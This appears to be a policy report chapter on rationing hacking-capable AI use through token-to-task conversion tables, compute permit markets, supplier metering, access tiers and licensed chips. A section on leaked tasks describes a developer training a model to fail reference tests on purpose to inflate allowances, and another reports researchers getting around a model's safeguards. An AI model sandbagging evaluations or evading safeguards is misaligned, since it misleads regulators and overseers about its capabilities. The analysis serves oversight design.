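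Revisions also change what existing commitments require, which Gillenwater compares to moving the net after someone has kicked the ball. Suppose a company emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 100 tonnes of methane a year, and promises to cut its total by 10%. With the 1996 factor of 21 for methane, its total is 3,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and it keeps the promise by cutting 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With the 2013 factor of 28, its original total was 3,800 tonnes, and the same cut is only 8.2%.

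The Kyoto Protocol avoided the problem by fixing the 1996 values. Under the Paris Agreement, countries use the 2013 values until they jointly agree to adopt later ones, so a new IPCC report does not by itself change anyone's obligations.

This system works because the gases share a measurable effect, the conversion factors change slowly, and governments accept the body that calculates the factors and a rule about which edition applies.

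### Converting tokens into tasks

For AI, the shared effect could be success at a fixed set of reference tasks. Testers would run each model on a task many times and calculate

expected tokens per success = tokens per attempt / probability of success

This is cost per success, with tokens in place of dollars. Take two invented models, A and B, and a break-in at a practice network:

| | Model A | Model B |
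|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 10 million | 4 million |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Expected tokens per success | 50 million | 5 million |
| Successes from a billion tokens | 20 | 200 |

One token on B counts as much as ten on A. If the regulator allows each firm 20 task equivalents a year, a firm can use a billion tokens on A or 100 million on B. It can also split its allowance evenly, using 500 million tokens on A and 50 million on B. The allowance stays at 20 when a better model comes out, because the new model gets its own row in the table.

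This is better than a multiplier based on the date, which is the same for every model in use that year. It also corrects for differences between tokenisers. If B's developer changed its tokeniser so that the same text made half as many tokens, B would use half as many tokens per success and its factor would double.

The testing is feasible but uses many tokens. If A succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, its true success rate is plausibly between about 13% and 29%, so it might need between 34 million and 79 million tokens per success. That range is narrow enough for many rules, but the 100 attempts use a billion tokens, as much as a firm's yearly allowance, and testers would have to repeat them for every model and task. They would also have to try several token budgets per attempt and use the most efficient one, since a customer would do the same.

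### How the choice of tasks sets the exchange rate

Now add a second task, writing a program that exploits a known flaw. Model A needs 10 million tokens per success and B needs 5 million, so one token on B is worth only two on A. To get a single factor for each model, the regulator has to decide how much each task counts:

| Mix of reference tasks | Value of one B token, in A tokens |
|---|---|
| Break-ins only | 10 |
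| Nine break-ins for each exploit | 9.2 |
| One break-in for each exploit | 6 |
| One break-in for every nine exploits | 2.8 |
| Exploits only | 2 |

In the middle row, one break-in and one exploit together take 60 million tokens on A and 10 million on B, a ratio of 6. But equal weights can also mean splitting the tokens equally between the two tasks. A billion tokens then produce 10 break-ins and 50 exploits on A, and 100 of each on B, so the ratio of total successes is 200 to 60, or about 3.3. Both calculations use the same test results and treat the tasks equally in some sense.

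The error in the factor gives customers a way to do more than the regulator intended. Suppose the regulator chooses a factor of 6 and sets the limit at a billion A tokens, or 167 million B tokens. The limit allows these amounts:

| | Using A | Using B |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 20 | 33 |
| Exploits | 100 | 33 |

Customers will use B for break-ins and A for exploits. If they can trade permits, those who get the most from them can buy more, so total use may rise even though the number of permits doesn't.

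A regulator worried about the worst case could assume that each customer does whichever task is most harmful with the model they have. If a break-in and an exploit are equally harmful, a billion tokens can do at most 100 units of harm on A and 200 on B, so the factor is 2. If a break-in is at least five times as harmful as an exploit, the factor is 10. This approach seems more suitable than an average for a safety rule, but it requires the regulator to decide how harmful each task is instead of how often customers do it. Testers can't determine that by running the models, just as climate scientists can't work out how much the next 20 years should matter.

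The regulator could also keep separate factors for break-ins and exploits, and charge customers according to what they did. That would avoid the averaging, but someone would have to find out what each customer used their tokens for.

### Tasks that the older model can't do

The table has a worse problem if B can also break into a well-defended network, at 20 million tokens per success, while A fails every time. The two models then differ in reach, the share of tasks a model can do at all. A's tokens per success is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by a success rate of zero.

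Testers could still put a lower bound on the factor. If A fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3%. At 10 million tokens per attempt, A then needs at least about 340 million tokens per success, which makes one B token worth at least 17 A tokens. After 1,000 failures, the bound would be about 170. The bound would depend mostly on how many attempts the testers made, and the true factor might be infinite.

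Leaving the task out would avoid this, but the table would then ignore B's most dangerous new ability. Applying a factor of 170 to all of B's tokens would have the opposite fault, because a customer who used B to write exploits would get less than a fiftieth as many as one who used A.

Climate scientists have an easier job when they add a gas. The 1996 report had no factor for nitrogen trifluoride, the 2001 report gave it a 100-year value of 10,800, and the 2007 report raised that to 17,200. Those figures were uncertain, but scientists could estimate a ratio because the new gas trapped heat as the others did. There is no such ratio for a successful attack on the well-defended network, because no number of failed attempts by A is equivalent to one.

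A regulator could group models with similar abilities, use a conversion table within each group, and set a separate allowance for any group with a dangerous new ability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could share a table because both broke into the Zero Energy network. Based on their median costs on that network, $1 spent on GPT-6.2 Astra is worth about $2.60 spent on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol would belong to another group, and customers could not exchange one group's allowance for the other's.

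This means there is no single unit for all dangerous use, but the regulator can still compare models that differ mainly in efficiency and reliability. It would work less well if every new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, because there would soon be almost as many groups as models.

### Leaked tasks and deliberate failures

The conversion factors depend on how well each model does on the reference tasks, which may not reflect how well it does elsewhere. If a solution to the practice break-in gets into B's training data, B might complete it with 500,000 tokens instead of 5 million. The table would then count each B token as 100 A tokens, and B's customers would lose nine-tenths of their allowance even though B had become no better at attacking real networks.

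Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk, but it also makes the factors harder for companies to challenge. The regulator will still have to replace tasks eventually, because some will leak and others will stop resembling the networks that real attackers face. Testers can keep the scale continuous by running the same models on old and new tasks for a while, much as Zhu did with anchor tests.

Each replacement adds some error. If each error is 20% in a random direction, ten replacements would typically leave the task equivalent off from its original value by a factor of about 1.8. If every error goes the same way, for example because the new tasks are always slightly easier than testers think, the factor is 6.2.

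A table like this would also give developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to seek low ones. If B's developer trained it to fail half of the reference break-ins it could complete, its measured success rate would drop from 80% to 40%. Its expected tokens per success would double from 5 million to 10 million, which would double every customer's token allowance. The developer could then sell twice as many tokens without any change in what the model did for customers.

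Commercial pressure would partly offset this, since few companies want to advertise a model that fails. But a developer could make its model fail only on tasks that resemble the regulator's, which would hardly affect sales. Testers could check whether the model does suspiciously worse on the reference tasks than on similar tasks they had never used before. They could also ask independent experts to get the best performance possible from the model, and use that result in the table.

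### What a revision does to existing permits

A row in the table can need revising even though a finished model doesn't change. Customers learn to get more out of the model by writing better instructions or connecting it to better tools, and testers find mistakes in their earlier measurements. Either can change the value of permits that customers already hold.

Suppose a firm buys permits for 100 task equivalents when the table lists B at 5 million tokens per success, so it expects to use 500 million tokens. Testers then halve the figure to 2.5 million, so the firm's permits cover only 250 million tokens. If better tools have doubled B's efficiency, the firm can still do 100 tasks. If the firm doesn't have those tools, or the earlier measurement was wrong, it has lost half of what it paid for.

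Issuing the permits in B tokens would protect the firm, but better tools would then double the dangerous use its permits allowed. Either the permit holder or the public must bear the risk of a revision. The regulator can reduce that risk by letting permits expire after a few months, although a firm planning a year of security work would find short permits less useful.

Announcing revisions in advance can also cause a rush of use before they take effect. If customers learn in November that their token allowance will halve in January, they will want to use as much as they can in December. The regulator could prevent the rush by applying the change immediately, but companies would have little time to plan.

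Freezing the table, as the Kyoto Protocol did, would settle most of these arguments. That was reasonable for methane, whose conversion factor changes slowly. But a frozen AI table would have no row for a new model, and developers sometimes release one within three months of the last. The regulator could freeze existing rows for a year at a time but would have to keep adding new ones, and developers would have to wait for a new model to be tested before selling it to customers with a quota.

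### Permit markets for compute

Two recent proposals would let companies trade the right to use computing power. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, proposes "risk-weighted" permits for large training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for such runs and require developers to hold permits for their share. Independent evaluations of each developer would set a multiplier on the number of permits it needed.

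If two developers each planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the one with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.5 and need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the one with weak safeguards might have a multiplier of 2 and need permits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are invented, as Christoph doesn't give a formula. Developers could sell spare permits, and random audits with rising penalties would discourage cheating. If the regulator auctioned the permits, the money could pay for auditors in countries that lack them.

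Christoph argues that compute is even easier to measure than carbon emissions, because cloud companies already record it by the chip-hour. That is a good argument about counting, but a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whatever its source, while a FLOP of training accomplishes more every year. A fixed cap would loosen unless the regulator lowered it or raised the multipliers. The multiplier would therefore have to reflect both a developer's safeguards and the efficiency of its methods, and evaluators would have to choose it before the training run, when there is no finished model to test.

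Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and expects disputes over which runs count and whether developers are splitting them up to stay below the threshold. He compares the permits to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. He notes that the European carbon market began with too many permits and a price crash, but that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Regulators there fixed the problem by tightening the cap, and they did not have to work out each year how much pollution a permit represented.

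Bornstein and Bedi's scheme covers inference and aims at efficiency, so it needs only a simple physical conversion. Each company would get a yearly allowance of

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the company's own FLOP use, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the electricity that an efficient company needs per FLOP, and the assistance factor lets the government favour or penalise particular companies. With an assistance factor of 1, a company that needs 20% less electricity per FLOP than the benchmark could perform 25% more FLOP than its past output, sell its spare allowances, or save them for later years.

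Their proof that the scheme reduces computation assumes that a company weighs the cost of FLOP against the better performance they bring. Without the scheme, its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where x is the number of FLOP, a is the cost of each, and k describes how quickly extra FLOP improve performance. If each FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, then a + b replaces a. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, for example, x falls from 1 to 0.5.

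The proof is sound for that purpose, but it doesn't carry over to dangerous use. It holds k and the company's methods fixed, whereas the scheme is supposed to make companies find better methods. With better methods, half as many FLOP could do as much hacking as before, or more. The allowances also grow with output, to avoid driving companies abroad, so a company that used more AI this year would get a larger allowance later. A hacking limit that grew with each customer's past hacking would do little to restrict hacking. Letting companies save unused allowances is also a problem, because a FLOP saved in one year would accomplish more with the next year's model.

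Either market could use task equivalents instead of FLOP, which would remove the automatic loosening. But traders would then have a financial interest in every row of the table, and the regulator could expect a dispute over each one.

### Who may change the numbers

Someone needs legal authority to revise a table quickly. The European Union has given the European Commission some of this authority for the AI Act's training threshold. *Article 51* of the Act says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary. Delegated acts are rules that the Commission can make without a new law, under powers lawmakers have given it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a duty to update the threshold, although "when necessary" leaves the Commission a good deal of judgement.

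The Commission has this power under Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

The law is less clear about which way the threshold should move. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, but its aim of having the threshold "reflect the state of the art" is a reason to raise it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, and can classify a model below the threshold as high-impact if its capabilities are equivalent. Those powers could support a conversion table for deciding which models to regulate, but a quota on customers' use would probably need a new law.

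Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest how to choose a new number. They propose an international limit on the compute used in a training run, and a panel of experts would revise this limit regularly. When a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would lower the limit. If the new model needed a third as much compute, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might become 3.3 × 10²⁴.

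They reject tests as the main trigger for regulation because a test can miss dangers nobody has thought of, but they accept tests for adjusting the compute limit. This division makes sense for training. They don't specify which tests to use, and they recommend a large safety margin until testing improves.

A threshold set relative to the leading model needs no panel. In one version that Kumar and Manning consider, a regulator would note the largest existing model every three months, and the rule would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast of the number of models covered is steady, but their 90% range runs from 6 to 35 a year. The number that would have met this test in past years also varied, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. A narrower band, limited to models with at least about a third of the leading model's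 compute, would cover a median of 6 to 8 models a year.

That method may suit a regulator who wants a manageable number of models to examine, but it would be a poor way to limit use. Suppose the law allowed each customer a billion tokens on the leading model, or the equivalent on another. While Model A led, that would be enough for 20 break-ins. Once Model B took the lead, it would be enough for 200, without anyone having decided to allow more. A customer who stayed with Model A would then get 10 billion tokens, the equivalent of a billion on Model B.

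## Who could count dangerous use, and what would they miss?

A limit on use works only if somebody can count that use. AI companies already count the tokens their customers use over the internet, because they charge for those tokens, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what the customers accomplish.

### What AI companies already record

When a customer's software sends a request to a model, the supplier returns a usage record with the answer. In a September 2026 review of ways to govern inference, Ansari found these records at all four suppliers studied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic's record lists each kind of token separately, so a regulator could decide later which kinds to count.

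All four suppliers also link requests to an account, but they don't always know who is using the account. When Anthropic introduced identity checks in 2026, one of its engineers told a worried user that the checks applied only to "a small subset of users," according to Gizmodo.

Suppliers delete conversations fairly quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply for it to keep none of their content. Google logs requests and answers for 60 days on certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, whatever the developer's own policy. A regulator who asked in December about a firm's use in March could probably still get the token totals, which suppliers need for their accounting, but not the text showing what the firm did.

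The same companies already limit use, though mostly by the minute. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. A customer who used the lowest tier's full token allowance every minute could send almost 16 billion input tokens in a year. To enforce a yearly limit of a billion, the company would have to keep a running total for each customer and cut the customer off at the limit.

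That would not be a big change, because prepaid credit works the same way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 after a suspension, subscribers on most plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for the first week, and needed credits after that. So Anthropic can already ration a powerful model, and a regulator would mainly have to give a different reason for doing so.

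### Who can see each quantity

| Quantity | Who can count it | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The manufacturer and the data-centre operator | Whether the chips are busy |
| FLOP | The data-centre operator | What the calculations achieved |
| Tokens | The company serving the model | Whether the answers were useful or harmful |
| Completed tasks | Often only the user | How much harm each one did |

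Outsiders can count chips without access to software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 also depends on a count of chips.

FLOP are harder to count because an operator has to know how busy the chips were. Operators already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. In an earlier review about hardware, Ansari describes programs that use such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on users who disguise their work. Recognising harmful inference this way would be much harder, because a model does nearly the same arithmetic whether it is translating a letter or writing an exploit.

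Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs to check the register. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

This could work for large training runs and still fail for hacking. Suppose a data centre has 758 H100s, about the number that the remote-access rule allows, and inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 98% of the year. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in the other 2%, roughly a fiftieth of the European training threshold. But if a successful break-in takes 4 million tokens at a trillion FLOP each, that is enough compute for about 47,000 break-ins.

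The company serving the model can count tokens exactly and can sometimes see whether a task was completed. For example, when a security firm uses a model to attack a network, the model proposes a command, the firm's software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text. By reading that text, the company could often tell whether the attack worked, but not reliably whether the network belonged to a client, a victim or a test laboratory. It would also miss any step the firm did by hand or with another supplier's model.

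The quantities closest to the danger are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Anyone with the bill can count tokens, but counting break-ins requires reading records of what customers do and asking them about whatever the records don't show.

### The privacy objection

Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. Banks monitor individual payments in more than 200 jurisdictions under international rules against money laundering. But a payment record contains little more than an amount and two parties, while a conversation with a model may contain a company's source code or someone's medical history.

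One reply is to collect only totals, since a regulator learns little about a firm's business from its monthly token count. This answers most of the objection for FLOP and tokens, but it doesn't help anyone count tasks.

Another option is to have software read the requests and report only a number. Anthropic already runs classifiers, small AI systems that check requests to Fable 5 and its answers for dangerous hacking. If they block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 handles it instead. The company could count each customer's blocked requests without any person reading them.

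That count would be far too high, because Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. A larger share would be right among security firms, which make many more requests of this kind. Even then, one break-in might produce a single flag or several hundred.

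A supplier could also run the count inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the text private and can prove which program ran. Google and Nvidia sell the technology, but Ansari found that none of the four suppliers offered it for ordinary requests to a model.

For a small group of approved customers, consent may work better than any of this technology. A firm that wants a model with strong hacking ability could agree to monitoring as a condition of access. Its clients would need to agree too, since the logs would describe their security flaws. A regulator who collected those logs would have a list of companies that someone had recently broken into, some of which might not have fixed those flaws yet.

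### How much of the technology exists

Ansari's review covers twenty mechanisms. Six monitor use, seven verify that the records are true, and seven restrict what users or models can do. The review rates each one by how soon it could be ready:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major supplier already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | Two to three years of engineering | 2 |
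| Requires R&D | Five to ten years of research | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 |

The fifteen include token records, account identity, rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. The top rating means that a commercial product exists, which is a much lower standard than a regulator would need. Token records get this rating even though an outsider cannot independently check whether a supplier keeps them honestly.

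For that reason, the review also assesses each mechanism against four groups: developers, companies or governments that run a model, users, and people who retrain a model. It considers each group at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state.

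None of the mechanisms reviewed is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own computers, where a supplier's records, filters and quotas don't apply. The review gives partial credit to secure enclaves, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits. The credit for rate limits seems generous. Ansari argues that even a state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government with enough data centres of its own would not.

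These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. On the usual statistic for agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two raters scored 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven items, changing a single rating moves the 0.74 figure by about 0.13.

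The result about states came from the analysis of adversaries, which nobody re-rated. Ansari also searched the suppliers' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full, and the evidence on Amazon came from one guide of about 4,800 pages. The result about states probably doesn't depend much on these limitations, because a supplier can't keep records for computers it doesn't run.

### Use that nobody would count

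The same gap exists when people run openly released models on their own hardware. No company counts the tokens, and Ansari's readiness ratings exclude this use. Scher and Thiergart think inference in general is difficult to monitor, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping a model's parameters in one heavily guarded data centre and monitoring it closely, but this is impossible once a developer has published the parameters.

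A developer's internal use doesn't appear on any customer's bill either. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A limit on customers would have covered none of the model's use at that point. The EU AI Act applies to models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail what this means for inference. A regulator could require developers to meter their staff's use, but developers would then be counting their own use.

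A count can also miss use that is spread over many accounts, often for innocent reasons. For example, a firm may buy from two suppliers, each of which sees only its own share. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. To add up use across suppliers, a regulator would need them all to verify their customers' identities and record them in the same way. Governments have built international bodies to share this kind of information in the fight against money laundering, but AI regulators have no equivalent.

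The count would therefore be most accurate for approved security firms, which have contracts and known addresses, and would miss many of the people a regulator worries about more.

### Deciding who gets access

Companies and governments have mostly restricted who may use hacking-capable models rather than how much they use them. In April 2026, OpenAI began to focus less on what its models would do and more on checking who was asking, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to approve thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

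By August, OpenAI had two tiers of access. The upper one, Daybreak Red, includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests and can find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI assigns customers to tiers by identity and purpose, which doesn't require a unit of use.

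The US government used the same approach much more abruptly in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small group of cyber defenders. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both versions.

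Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic objected that the order did not specify the security concern, and later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

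The US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

An access rule avoids the problem of comparing tokens on different models, but it still depends on records. Anthropic knew how many tokens each account had used but did not know which accounts belonged to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to identify them. Access rules also don't limit a wrongly approved customer's use, which is the main reason to add a quota.

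### Chips that stop when a licence runs out

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes chips built to do only a licensed amount of training or inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs new permission to continue. If each licence covers only a small amount, the licensing authority can switch a model off by not renewing the licence.

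An H100 with a licence for 10²¹ FLOP would run for about a month at 40% utilisation and then stop. This would apply whether its owner was a cloud company, a developer or someone running an open model in private, so metered chips could close the largest gaps in suppliers' records. Aguirre also answers the privacy objection by suggesting that the system could report only meter readings, with no access to data or models, and that outsiders could inspect its software to confirm this.

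The meter would still count FLOP, which are a flawed measure of danger. The chip would stop once it had used the FLOP its licence allowed, whether that was enough for 250 break-ins or, with a more efficient model, 8,000.

Aguirre's own limits are much too high to ration hacking, because he designed them to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of that computation at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. He calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk." He accepts that better algorithms might require lower caps or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

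Views differ on how soon such chips could exist. Aguirre believes current chips already have the hardware for a first version, while Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research. Both have a point, because the H100 already has counters that track its FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are not secure against tampering by the chip's owner.

One proposed design would put as many as 10,000 small security circuits on each chip to check the licence and count down the allowance. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor,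 which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips.

The slower route would take five and a half to eight years to make metered chips widespread. If the FLOP needed for a break-in fell by a factor of three each year, an allowance set at the start would by then be enough for at least 400 times as many break-ins as when it was set.
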